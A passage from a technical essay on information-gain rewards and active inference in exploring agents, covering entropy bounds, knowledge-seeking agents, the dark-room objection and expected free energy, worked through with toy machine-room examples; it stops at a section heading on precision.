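The gain from the first observation is $H(W) - H(W \mid o_1)$, the gain from the second is $H(W \mid o_1) - H(W \mid o_1, o_2)$, and so on. When these are added up, every middle term cancels. What remains is the mutual information between the world and the agent's whole history, meaning the amount by which knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the world:

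$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(W; o_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}) = H(W) - H(W \mid o_1, \dots, o_n) \le H(W)$$

This is the chain rule for information. The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative when the hypotheses are countable. Actions don't change the result, since the agent chooses them based on what it has already seen, and the choice itself gives it no new information about the world.

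So the agent's prior beliefs set the maximum total information gain it can expect. A better policy can gain information sooner, or gain more of it, but cannot raise that maximum. In the machine room the maximum is 1 bit, and after ten looks the agent can expect to have gained all but 0.003 bits of it. From then on, almost any other reward in the environment will outweigh the information left to gain from the machine.

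The ceiling depends on what the agent believes, whether or not it is right, so an overconfident agent can lack curiosity about something it has wrong. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that the machine has the high setting when it actually has the low one. Its prior entropy is only 0.08 bits, so it expects to learn almost nothing from looking.

### How the total grows with the model class

An agent with $K$ hypotheses can expect to gain at most $\log_2 K$ bits in total. A machine with 1,024 possible settings could therefore supply at most 10 bits, after which exploring it would earn no more reward.

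Now replace the machine's two settings with a dial that its maker could have turned to any probability between 0 and 1. A continuous range contains infinitely many hypotheses, so there is no fixed ceiling. The error in the agent's estimate of the dial shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ looks. Four times as much data halves the error, and halving the range of plausible values is worth one bit. The total therefore grows as half the logarithm of $n$. For a regular model, one whose $d$ parameters the data can pin down separately and smoothly, it is

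$$I(W; o_1, \dots, o_n) \approx \frac{d}{2}\log n + \text{constant}$$

and the gain from each further look is about $d/(2n)$. That figure is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The first look at the dial is worth 0.28 bits and the hundredth about 0.007. This reward never quite runs out, but all it buys is further decimal places of a number that the agent was already estimating. In the terms used for widening, the agent's estimates improve while its coverage and scope stay where they were.

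Data can provide more information when the class of possible models is richer. In *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby measured how much the past of a data stream reveals about its future. If past and future are linked only by unknown parameters that unlimited data would reveal, this quantity equals the information the past carries about those parameters. They found that, as data accumulates, the quantity can level off, grow logarithmically with a coefficient proportional to the number of parameters, or grow as a power of the amount of data. The power law appears when no finite list of parameters is enough to describe the model, as in learning an arbitrary smooth curve.

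They illustrated this with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, a fixed force linked each spin to its neighbour. The last spin seen contained everything useful for predicting the next, so the curve was flat. In the second, the force took a new random value every 400,000 spins. A longer stretch of chain gave a better estimate of the current value, and the curve was logarithmic. In the third, random forces also linked distant spins, with weaker links over longer distances. Longer stretches revealed more of the weak links, and the curve followed a power law. Total entropy grew in proportion to length in all three chains, so it did not show this difference.

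The table compares some model classes, taking $\sqrt{n}$ bits as an example of a power law.

| What is unknown | Total after $n$ looks, in bits | Gain at look 100 | Gain at look 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two settings | At most 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| One parameter | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ + constant | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| Ten parameters | $5\log_2 n$ + constant | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| No finite list of parameters | $\sqrt{n}$ | 0.05 | 0.005 |

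The gain per look falls in every row. Bialek and colleagues show that this must happen in any stream whose statistics stay the same over time. The information that past observations give about the future must grow more slowly than the number of observations, so the average per observation tends to zero however complex the source is. Bialek and colleagues note that most of the information anyone collects over a long period therefore has no predictive value.

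### New places and changing worlds

This result need not apply to an agent that can always choose to look somewhere new. Suppose there is an endless corridor of machine rooms, with each setting chosen independently. A first look in any room gives 0.531 bits and a second look only 0.211, so an agent that maximises information gain looks once in each room and moves on, gaining 0.531 bits per step forever. Its coverage grows without limit, but it is never more than 90% sure of any setting, it predicts the next room no better than the first, and it represents the world with the same two kinds of variable throughout. A steady information-gain reward therefore doesn't prove that the agent's understanding is getting deeper or its scope wider.

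Changes in the environment also give the agent new information to gain. Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of switching to its other setting at every step, and the agent knows this. An agent that leaves the room certain of the setting can expect to gain 0.31 bits from a look twenty steps later, and 0.52 bits after a hundred steps, almost as much as on its first visit. In the long run, the machine's switches generate only 0.08 bits of new information per step, and noise hides some of that from the agent, so the reward settles at a low level above zero.

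This reward leads the agent to keep an old variable up to date. The agent returns to the machine only because its model allows for switching. If it had assumed that the machine was fixed, it would have become nearly certain, computed an information gain close to zero and stayed away while its knowledge became outdated. A changing world therefore sustains an agent's curiosity only about things the agent believes can change.

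### Agents that seek only knowledge

The most general version of an information-seeking agent considers every world that a computer could simulate, instead of a list of rooms. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that works for any countable list of hypotheses about its environment, and focuses mainly on the list of all computable environments, including those with random elements. The agent's prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe.

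If $w(\nu)$ is the agent's current weight on environment $\nu$, and $\xi$ is the weighted average of all their predictions, the agent picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\nu^{\pi} \,\|\, \xi^{\pi}\big)$$

KL here is the relative entropy between what one environment would produce under that policy and what the average predicts. A policy scores well if the hypotheses predict different outcomes for it. For one look at the machine, each setting gives the light a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and the average is 0.5. The relative entropy is 0.531 bits in both cases, which matches the earlier figure.

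Orseau and colleagues prove that the knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An agent that maximises task reward with the same prior learns the value of its own policy, but in general it does not learn what its other actions would have led to, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The knowledge-seeking agent also does not count noise as information. In *Hooked on Noise*, an online demonstration, it explores a grid normally, while agents that seek entropy stay at a tile with random outputs.

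The proof requires that the true environment is on the agent's list, that a best information-gathering policy exists, and that the agent's total information gain is finite. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives three ways to keep the total finite. The agent can plan up to a fixed horizon, give less weight to later gains (discounting), or start from a prior with finite entropy. Solomonoff's prior has infinite entropy because it spreads its weight so thinly over long programs, so there is no overall limit on the information the agent can gain. An agent with this prior is the nearest thing in theory to one that never runs out of things to learn, because its model class contains every computable pattern from the start, which no real agent's model class does.

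Nobody can run such an agent exactly, but Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal version in the limit. The program's guesses about what to do eventually settle on the right answer, though it has no general way to detect when they have.

BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore described in 2013, combines knowledge-seeking with a task. It compares the best information gain available over its planning horizon with a threshold that falls slowly towards zero. If the gain is above the threshold, the agent explores for the length of the horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step towards task reward. If the threshold were fixed at 0.01 bits and the prior entropy were 1 bit, each round of exploration would gain more than 0.01 bits on average, so the agent should expect fewer than 100 rounds in total. With a falling threshold it may never stop exploring for good, but Leike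 and Hutter note that the fraction of steps it spends exploring goes to zero. Its designers want this because the agent's task performance then approaches the best possible on average. But if the aim is an ever-wider model, the same result is a concern, because exploration will become rare.

### Estimating the gain with neural networks

A neural network has too many parameters for its uncertainty to be calculated exactly. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) reviews the approximations that researchers use instead. The earliest, VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016), gives the network a probability distribution over its parameters, updates the distribution after each step, and rewards the agent according to how much it changed. These updates take a lot of computation. The agent also can't use the reward to plan, because it can't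 compute the reward until it has seen the result of its action.

An ensemble avoids both difficulties. The designer trains several networks to predict the next observation, and treats each as one hypothesis about the world. The expected information gain is then the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions:

$$\mathrm{EIG} \approx H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(o)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m(o)]$$

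This measures how much the $M$ networks disagree. In the machine room, if one of two networks predicts light with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, the estimate is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is the exact answer. In the coin room, both would predict 0.5, so the estimate would be zero.

Because disagreement depends only on predictions, an agent can compute it for actions it has only imagined. Plan2Explore, from Ramanan Sekar and colleagues in 2020, trains its policy on imagined sequences inside a learned world model and rewards the policy for reaching situations where an ensemble's predictions differ. The agent can then deliberately seek out distant situations where its predictions are uncertain, whereas most of the rewards in the previous section reflect novelty only after the agent has arrived.

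If all the networks in the ensemble make the same mistake, perhaps because they share a design and have learned from the same data, their disagreement is zero. The formula then gives the agent no reward for exploring, even though its model is still wrong.

Researchers had used information-gain bonuses for years without proving much about them. Caron and colleagues prove that the bonus fades to zero as data accumulate, and that the agent then values each situation as it would for the task alone. Their proof assumes a fixed rule with added random noise of constant size, and a prior that gives enough weight to rules close to the true one.

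They also derive a rate for one common type of model. If the rule has $D$ inputs and smoothness $\alpha$, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it, the bonus shrinks as

$$n^{-1/(2 + D/\alpha)}$$

With a smoothness of 2, a tenfold drop takes a thousand times as much data for two inputs and ten million times as much for ten. So in a complicated environment, the reward may last longer than any training run, even though in theory it must vanish. This rate applies to passively collected data, and an agent that chooses its own data might learn faster.

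In a small demonstration, Caron and colleagues trained an ensemble on data that were much noisier in the middle of the range than at the edges. Total entropy peaked in the middle, but the information-gain estimate stayed low there because the ensemble had plenty of data. The estimate was high only where data were scarce.

### An alarm that may never ring

None of this guarantees that an agent with the highest possible intrinsic reward has explored well. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) test this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They set aside how an agent learns and work out exactly which policies maximise each reward.

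For this comparison, one policy explores at least as well as another if its history could stand in for the other's. This means that some procedure, possibly a randomised one, can turn the first policy's records into records with the same probabilities as those the second would have collected. The match need not be exact, but the procedure must be able to make it as close as required, using as much of the first policy's history as necessary. It must also work in every possible world, without information about which one is real.

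Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine in inspection mode or play mode. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play mode keeps the display active, and the agent can influence the digits it shows, but they follow a known random rule and reveal nothing about the alarm. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

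Inspection is the better choice by this standard. An agent that inspected can generate fake display outputs from the known rule and copy what it heard from the alarm, which gives it everything a playing agent would have. A playing agent can't reproduce everything an inspecting agent has, because the alarm might still ring after any length of silence, and any rule for guessing the missing answer will be wrong at least half the time in some possible world.

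Several well-known rewards choose play:

- A count-based bonus does so whenever the agent is scored over 64 steps or more, because the active display keeps producing less common symbols.
- Rewards for surprising observations do so under every rate of discounting, because the display is random.
- Empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it senses, does so because the display responds to the buttons.

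In separate small examples, three other objectives also did not reliably lead to the informative option. The best policies never chose it under a reward for varied states, chose it a third of the time under a reward for varied actions and outcomes, and chose it at most half the time under a reward for acquiring distinguishable skills. Compression progress, a form of learning progress that Schmidhuber proposed, can fail too. If the designer fixes the compressor before deciding which of two buttons is informative, the buttons can always be arranged so that pressing the useless one is among the best policies.

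Another example shows how information gain differs from measures that look much like it. Of two policies for learning four unknown bits, the first reveals all four at once, while the second reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first policy and 3 for the second, so the first ranks higher. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities is 1.875 for the first policy and 3 for the second, 1 for each bit. The second policy earns more under this reward, despite revealing less, because it reveals the bits one at a time and the changes at each step are added together.

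### When every policy earns two bits

In the alarm example, an agent that maximizes information gain will inspect if it has a finite horizon or discounts the future. If it sums information gain over an unlimited life without discounting, the total no longer distinguishes between the policies.

The prior assigns a probability of ½ to an alarm that never rings, ¼ to the earliest possible time, ⅛ to the next, and so on. Its entropy is 2 bits. An agent that inspects gets 1 bit immediately and expects 1 more from hearing when the alarm rings, if it does. An agent that plays gets nothing at first but learns from each moment of silence. After ten silent checks, it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,025 to the alarm still ringing later, and its remaining uncertainty shrinks towards zero. Every policy, including these two, ends up with 2 bits.

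The tie follows from the prior-entropy bound. Every policy eventually reaches that bound, so reaching it sooner doesn't increase the total. Because the total is an average, it can also hide long-lasting errors in rare cases. If the alarm is going to ring at the five-thousandth check, the playing agent will spend thousands of steps almost certain that it won't. The agent's prior makes such a world so unlikely that being wrong about it barely lowers the expected information gain. A chance of 1 in 1,025 is negligible if the agent is exploring to make ordinary predictions, but it may not be if the rare case is the dangerous one.

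This problem disappears when there are finitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the prior gives each world positive probability, and there are finitely many actions and observations, then a policy that explores strictly better has strictly higher total undiscounted information gain. If some policy explores completely, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that do. This is because the least likely world still has some positive probability $a$. If the average error across worlds is $\varepsilon$, the error in any single world is at most $\varepsilon / a$, so driving the average to zero drives every error to zero. The theorem doesn't require the agent ever to identify the real world with certainty. It extends to some infinite lists of worlds, but not to the one in the alarm example.

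An agent can't always explore everything. If it can read only one of two hidden bits and loses the other for good, every policy leaves at least one bit unread, and a reward can at best lead the agent to a compromise.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds. It adds up how badly the agent's history reproduces each of a list of experiments it could have run. The score depends on how its designer weights the experiments, and no algorithm can compute it in general. In 22 small test cases, they compared policies chosen with a short-horizon version of the score to policies chosen with a close relative of information gain. The score's policies had lower errors on longer experiments in 18 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. The researchers do not claim a general advantage, because they designed this comparison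 after inspecting the cases, and an earlier benchmark with criteria fixed in advance produced no wins.

They state two broader limits. First, their theorems describe policies that maximise a reward exactly, but a trained agent may fall short of its objective or gather extra evidence while pursuing it. Second, the results assume a given list of possible worlds, and how to check that list against a real environment remains an open problem.

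## Weighing information against preferences in active inference

An agent that values only information will explore as long as there is more to learn, but most agents have other goals too. In active inference, a designer gives the agent prior preferences, which are observations the agent is set to expect and therefore acts to bring about. The agent then scores each plan by its expected free energy, which accounts for both these preferences and the information the plan would yield. Whether the agent explores depends on how strong its preferences are compared with how much it could still learn.

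### Free energy as a bound on surprise

An agent never sees the hidden state of the world, $s$, only an observation, $o$. Ideally it would compute the exact probability of each hidden state given that observation, $P(s \mid o)$, but in a large model this takes too much computation. It therefore keeps approximate beliefs, $Q(s)$, and adjusts them to lower their free energy. Van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, write this quantity in a form equivalent to

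$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big] - \log_2 P(o)$$

The first term is the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs and the exact posterior. The second is the surprise of the observation. Relative entropy is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's beliefs match the exact posterior.

Suppose the agent first enters the machine room and sees the light. It had given even odds to seeing the light, so the surprise is 1 bit. If it keeps its old beliefs about the machine's setting, its free energy is 1.74 bits. If it updates to the correct odds of nine to one, its free energy falls to 1 bit, and no further change in its beliefs can lower it. To reduce the surprise itself, the agent has to act so that it next observes something it expects.

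### Two ways to write expected free energy

An agent choosing a plan doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it averages over the observations it predicts. Let $Q$ now stand for its predictions if it follows a given plan, and let $\tilde P(o)$ be its prior preferences, written as a probability distribution. Expected free energy is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s)}\big[\log_2 Q(s) - \log_2 P(s \mid o) - \log_2 \tilde P(o)\big]$$

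The first two terms compare the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. Their average is the expected information gain with its sign reversed, which gives the first form:

$$G = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o)}\big[\log_2 \tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{preference cost}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{IG}}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Lower scores are better. A plan does well if it leads to preferred observations, if it is informative, or both.

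The second form comes from writing the information gain as $H(o) - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[H(o \mid s)]$, as for the value of a single look:

$$G = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[Q(o)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[H(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the mismatch between what the agent expects to see and what it prefers to see. Ambiguity is how noisy its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world.

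The two forms are equal when preferences concern observations and the agent's predictions and updated beliefs follow exactly from its model. Van de Laar and colleagues derive the second form by assuming that approximate beliefs are close enough to the exact ones. An agent with poor approximations could therefore rank its plans differently under the two forms. The equality also does not generally hold if the designer attaches preferences to hidden states instead of observations.

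### Learning the state and learning the rules

The hidden quantity in these formulas can be a temporary fact or a rule that lasts. Karl Friston and colleagues introduced epistemic value in 2015 as information about hidden states, such as where a reward is today. In 2017 they added information about the model's parameters, such as how often a given cue is right. Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared the two in 2019 and found that a drive to learn hidden states leads agents to seek clear observations, while a drive to learn parameters leads them to try options whose outcomes they know little about.

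If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the total gain is the sum of both:

$$\mathrm{IG} = I(s; o) + I(\theta; o \mid s)$$

Suppose someone resets the machine every morning by tossing a coin. The first look each day gives the agent 0.531 bits about a hidden state, the machine's current setting. The rates at which the settings produce light are parameters, and once the agent has learned them, it has no reason to study them again. After that, its daily looks only update its estimate of a variable already in its model, as with the machine that switched at random.

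### The three rooms with a preference for darkness

Suppose an agent prefers darkness with probability 0.6 and light with probability 0.4, and plans one step ahead. The preference term in the sealed room's score is $-\log_2 0.6$, or 0.737 bits. In the other two rooms the agent expects light and dark equally often, so this term averages 1.029 bits. Information gain lowers the machine room's score by 0.531 bits.

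| Room | Preference cost | Information gain | Score | Risk | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.029 | 0.531 | **0.498** | 0.029 | 0.469 |
| Sealed | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0 |
| Coin | 1.029 | 0 | 1.029 | 0.029 | 1 |

The agent enters the machine room. The sealed room does badly on risk because the agent prefers a mixture of 60% darkness and 40% light, and the sealed room has no light.

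If the agent prefers darkness with probability 0.9, the scores are 1.206 for the machine, 0.152 for the sealed room and 1.737 for the coin, so it goes straight to the sealed room. Planning further ahead would not change this choice, because a first visit to the machine is 1.585 bits worse on preference than a visit to the sealed room, and the machine can provide only 1 bit of information in total.

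The agent switches at a preference of about 0.68. Above 0.8, it would not look even once at a light that it gave a 50% chance of coming on, even if the light completely settled a yes-or-no question.

Once the agent knows the machine's setting, the sealed room has the best score whatever the setting turned out to be.

| Preference for dark | What the agent knows | Machine | Sealed | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
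| 0.6 | Nothing yet | **0.498** | 0.737 | 1.029 |
| 0.6 | Machine is mostly dark | 0.795 | **0.737** | 1.029 |
| 0.6 | Machine is mostly light | 1.263 | **0.737** | 1.029 |
| 0.9 | Nothing yet | 1.206 | **0.152** | 1.737 |
| 0.9 | Machine is mostly dark | 0.469 | **0.152** | 1.737 |
| 0.9 | Machine is mostly light | 3.005 | **0.152** | 1.737 |

The agent with the mild preference leaves before it is certain. If its first look shows the light, the machine is probably the bright kind, and the score for a second look rises to 1.006. The agent then moves to the sealed room for good, with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about the machine. If the first look shows darkness, a second look scores 0.631 and the agent stays. It leaves after two dark looks in a row, when it is almost 99% sure. So it investigates bad news less thoroughly than good news, and its final beliefs are less reliable about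 the machines it dislikes.

### The dark-room objection

If minds exist to minimise surprise, it seems that people should shut themselves in dark, silent rooms. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied to this objection in 2012. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), revived it against predictive processing, the family of theories in which the mind mainly aims to reduce its prediction errors. An agent with no preferences and no information term would expect surprises of 1 bit, 1 bit and 0 in the three rooms, so it would choose the sealed room.

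Hunger doesn't obviously solve the problem. Sun and Firestone point out that someone lying in a dark room can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier until they die. The theory has to explain why predictable hunger would make them get up.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that an agent minimises the entropy of its states given its model, $H[S \mid m]$, rather than their entropy as such, $H[S]$. Most animals have evolved models in which they are fed, watered and moving about, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to be in a dark room.

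Sun and Firestone accept that this gets the agent out of the room, but worry that it explains too much. They compare it with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that if whatever people do counts as reinforcing, calling it reinforcing explains nothing. Similarly, one could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

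They also raise a problem about desire. If a thirsty person's desire to drink is a prediction that they are drinking, they could remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier. If they couldn't revise the prediction, they would have to drink, but people on hunger strike or observing a religious fast seem to revise such predictions.

Two groups replied in the same journal. In one reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that agents need optimistic predictions, such as expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, because these lead them to act. Agents hold predictions more firmly when they assign them more confidence, so a hunger striker can temporarily put a political commitment above a bodily one. In their account, agents can also learn their goals. A child's view of herself as brilliant at mathematics can become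 a goal, but if she finds that she isn't, she may turn it back into an ordinary belief and revise it.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely on information instead. To minimise surprise in the long run, an agent has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if this means more surprise at first. They concede that the approach may not explain every detail of why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models rather than a hypothesis that one experiment could refute.

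The rooms partly support both replies, but neither reply leads to lasting curiosity. To represent an agent that doesn't expect to sit in the dark, suppose its preferences assign light a probability of 0.6. The sealed room's score rises to 1.322, the worst of the three, and the agent enters the machine room. If the machine turns out to be mostly light, the agent stays there with nothing left to learn. If it is mostly dark, the agent moves to the coin room and watches random flashes indefinitely.

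The information reply works when the agent's preference for darkness is 0.6 but fails when it is 0.9. Even at 0.6, it works only until the agent has learned enough about the machine. A new machine would draw the agent out again, so its curiosity lasts as long as there are new things informative enough to outweigh its preference for darkness.

Learning preferences from experience could make an agent explore even less. Suppose an agent estimates its preferences from what it has seen, starting as if it had seen darkness six times and light four times. After three visits to the sealed room, its preference for darkness would be 9/13, or 0.69. This is above the threshold of 0.68, so the agent would ignore a new machine that it would have investigated three steps earlier.

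Sun and Firestone's charge of triviality holds if an observer can choose the preferences after seeing what the agent does, because some choice will explain either behaviour in the rooms. But if the preferences are fixed first, the scores predict exactly what the agent will do. The charge is therefore more serious for theories of people, whose preferences researchers have to infer from behaviour, than for artificial agents, whose designers can look the preferences up.

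### Whether the information term follows from free energy

Seth and colleagues say that the epistemic terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics and are not an ad hoc addition. Three of the four had taken a more critical view in a paper they released shortly before. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued that expected free energy is not simply free energy carried into the future. The more direct extension uses the beliefs the agent will hold after each observation, $Q(s \mid o)$, where expected free energy uses its beliefs beforehand, $Q(s)$. The two quantities differ by exactly the information gain:

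$$G = F_{\text{future}} - \mathrm{IG}$$

The direct extension therefore lacks the bonus for information. The three researchers broke the extension into parts and found that it discourages exploration. In the rooms example, with a preference of 0.6, removing the bonus raises the machine's score from 0.498 to 1.029, so the agent chooses the sealed room, as the dark-room objection predicts.

Van de Laar and colleagues agree that expected free energy doesn't have the general form of a free energy, and describe it as explicitly constructed to produce information-seeking. They also object that it mixes up the goal of planning with the method, because its definition includes an updated belief that the planner would normally have to work out. Their alternative keeps a standard free energy but adds a constraint that each future observation will take one definite value, so that planning takes into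 account that the agent will make those observations. In a simulated maze with an informative cue, their agent sought the cue and could expect reward in more versions of the task than an agent using expected free energy.

Others derive the term from physics. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, argues that if random fluctuations in an organism's own dynamics are small enough for classical mechanics to describe it, its most likely path minimises expected free energy, even if its surroundings are random. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, notes that derivations of this type need a "precise agent" assumption, under which future actions and observations have matching entropy. It is an open question whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

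The matter was still unsettled in 2026. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that existing methods use purpose-built search procedures to find plans, and argues that a theory based on minimising free energy should find them by inference alone.

When judging a particular agent, the origin of the information term matters less than whether the agent has it. An agent that "minimises free energy" may seek information, ignore it or avoid it, and the only way to tell is to look at the score it computes.

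### Comparison with optimal reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent can explore without an information bonus. If it plans perfectly under uncertainty, it will gather whatever information helps it earn reward, because it plans for how it could use what it learns. Researchers call this policy Bayes-optimal.

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa et al., 2020) describes a game with three levers. One outer lever wins money and the other loses it, and a player who chooses one cannot switch to the other. The middle lever pays nothing but reveals which outer lever wins. Friston and colleagues say the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. An active inference agent pulls the middle lever for its information and then wins.

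But only fixed sequences of actions have the same average payoff. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. "Middle, then left" is worth 0 on average, while "middle, then whichever lever it indicates" is worth 1. A Bayes-optimal agent considers plans of the second kind, so it pulls the middle lever even if it places no value on information itself.

Wei uses this difference to explain what the information term does. In its basic form, an active inference agent plans as if it would never update its beliefs, so it doesn't account for how an observation would improve its later choices. The information term partly makes up for this. Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward such an agent loses compared with a Bayes-optimal one, and the limit is lower with the information term than without it.

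The size of the improvement depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and on the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$. The bonus reduces the part of the limit that comes from ignoring future observations by a fraction

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma R_{\max}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, that is about 1%. Wei calls the limits conservative, and the true benefit could be larger. But reducing the upper limit on losses doesn't prove that actual losses are lower.

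The result also relies on strong assumptions. The expected information gain must be at least 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, at every step the agents consider. The machine room contains only 1 bit in total, and Wei acknowledges that in many practical problems the value of information soon drops to zero. Preferences must also be strong enough that the reward from an observation outweighs the information the agent can no longer collect afterwards.

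If preferences are weaker than that, information can distract the agent from its task. Wei shows this by deriving preferences from a task reward $R$, with $\tilde P(o) \propto \exp(\lambda R(o))$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference. The agent then in effect maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{IG}$$

In the rooms, raising the preference from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies $\lambda$ by 5.4. A Bayes-optimal agent that wanted darkness would go to the sealed room at either preference strength, because nothing it could learn about the machine would help it find a darker place. The active inference agent with the weak preference looks at the machine first. This step is wasted for the task, but it is the only way either agent learns anything about the machine.

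Friston and colleagues' "sophisticated" version does take future belief updates into account. They say that it matches Bayes-optimal planning in a limiting case and otherwise makes the agent seek more information than its task requires. Wei agrees that the information bonus makes the agent differ from a Bayes-optimal planner, and points out that the bonus no longer corrects an error, because this agent already plans for what it will learn. The extra exploration is useful if the agent is meant to keep widening its model, and a strong enough preference reduces it if the agent is meant to finish a task.

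### Agents that narrowed

Approximations can change what an agent seeks. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, found that if an agent simplifies its calculations by treating all its beliefs as independent of each other, its beliefs about future states no longer depend on which plan it follows. Most of the terms in expected free energy, including the preferences, then become the same for every plan. Only the entropy of the next hidden state still differs between plans, so the agent, which they call an outcome-blind certainty seeker, picks whichever plan makes the future most predictable. If light and dark counted as the hidden states in the three rooms, this agent would go to the sealed room even if its designer had given it a strong preference for light.

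Neural networks introduce further approximations. In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), Champion, Grześ and colleagues built agents that had to move a shape up, down, left or right to reach the correct side of a screen. They tested five versions of the score, one of which contained only reward. No agent with an epistemic term solved the task. The reward-only agent solved it, except when it picked actions at random in proportion to their estimated merit.

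The agent with the standard epistemic term almost always chose "down". Its internal model was confident about the effects of that action and very uncertain about the other three. The researchers estimated epistemic value using one network that predicted the next state and another that inferred it from the image, and they included the difference between the two in the score. A larger change in belief improves the score in the exact formula but worsened it in this estimate, so the agent did best by repeating an action whose effects it could already predict.

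Reversing the sign may not fully fix the problem. The researchers also tried a difference of entropies in both directions. Neither version solved the task, though one had a numerical failure during training. They conclude that the right form of epistemic value for deep networks is an open question.

In the same experiments, an agent that acted at random never solved the task, but it learned to predict the effects of its actions well. The agent that solved the task by maximising reward learned a noticeably poorer model of its world because, in succeeding, it encountered fewer kinds of situation.

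An agent can also narrow when its calculations are nearly exact. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed agents on a grid of 25 squares with food sources at two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The active inference agent had a low preference for death and equal preferences for all other states.

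When the agent strictly followed its scores, it went to one food source and stayed nearby. A setting called the inverse temperature controlled how strictly it followed them. At the lowest value tested, 0.5, it roamed over most of the grid and survived for 539 steps on average. At 10, it spent 99.8% of its time on one food source and survived for 4,883. At values of 3 and above, it almost never reached the other source.

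Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the active inference agent with one that maximises the variety of its possible future actions and does not seek information. When the two had similar lifespans, the second agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, against 3.8 for the active inference agent. The comparison depends somewhat on the penalty for death, which the researchers set at 100. A value consistent with the active inference agent's stated preferences would have been about 1,382, and at that value the agent lived longer and used even less of the grid.

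Avoiding starvation only partly explains why the agent stays put, because staying is also a good way to gather information in this world. Each source has a 20% chance of changing at every step, so an agent standing on one gains 0.72 bits per step by watching it. The other source is eight steps away. The agent would learn almost nothing on the walk and at most 1 bit on arrival, compared with 5.8 bits from staying for those eight steps. Even a purely information-seeking agent might therefore remain at one source and keep learning about a single variable.

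Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect that an active inference agent would explore more broadly in a richer environment, where many things are uncertain, not only food. That is plausible if distant places offer more information than the agent forgoes on the way there. But their agent knew from the start how its world worked, including how often food appeared, so it had no rules to discover.

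## Setting precision, and whether it can decide what is relevant

An agent learns more from an observation the more reliable it takes that observation to be. In active inference, the measure of this reliability is precision, the inverse of a signal's variance. Some researchers argue that precision also solves the frame problem, the problem of how an agent finds what is relevant without checking everything it knows. If they are right, an agent that sets its precisions well needs nothing else to decide what is relevant.

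### What precision does to a belief

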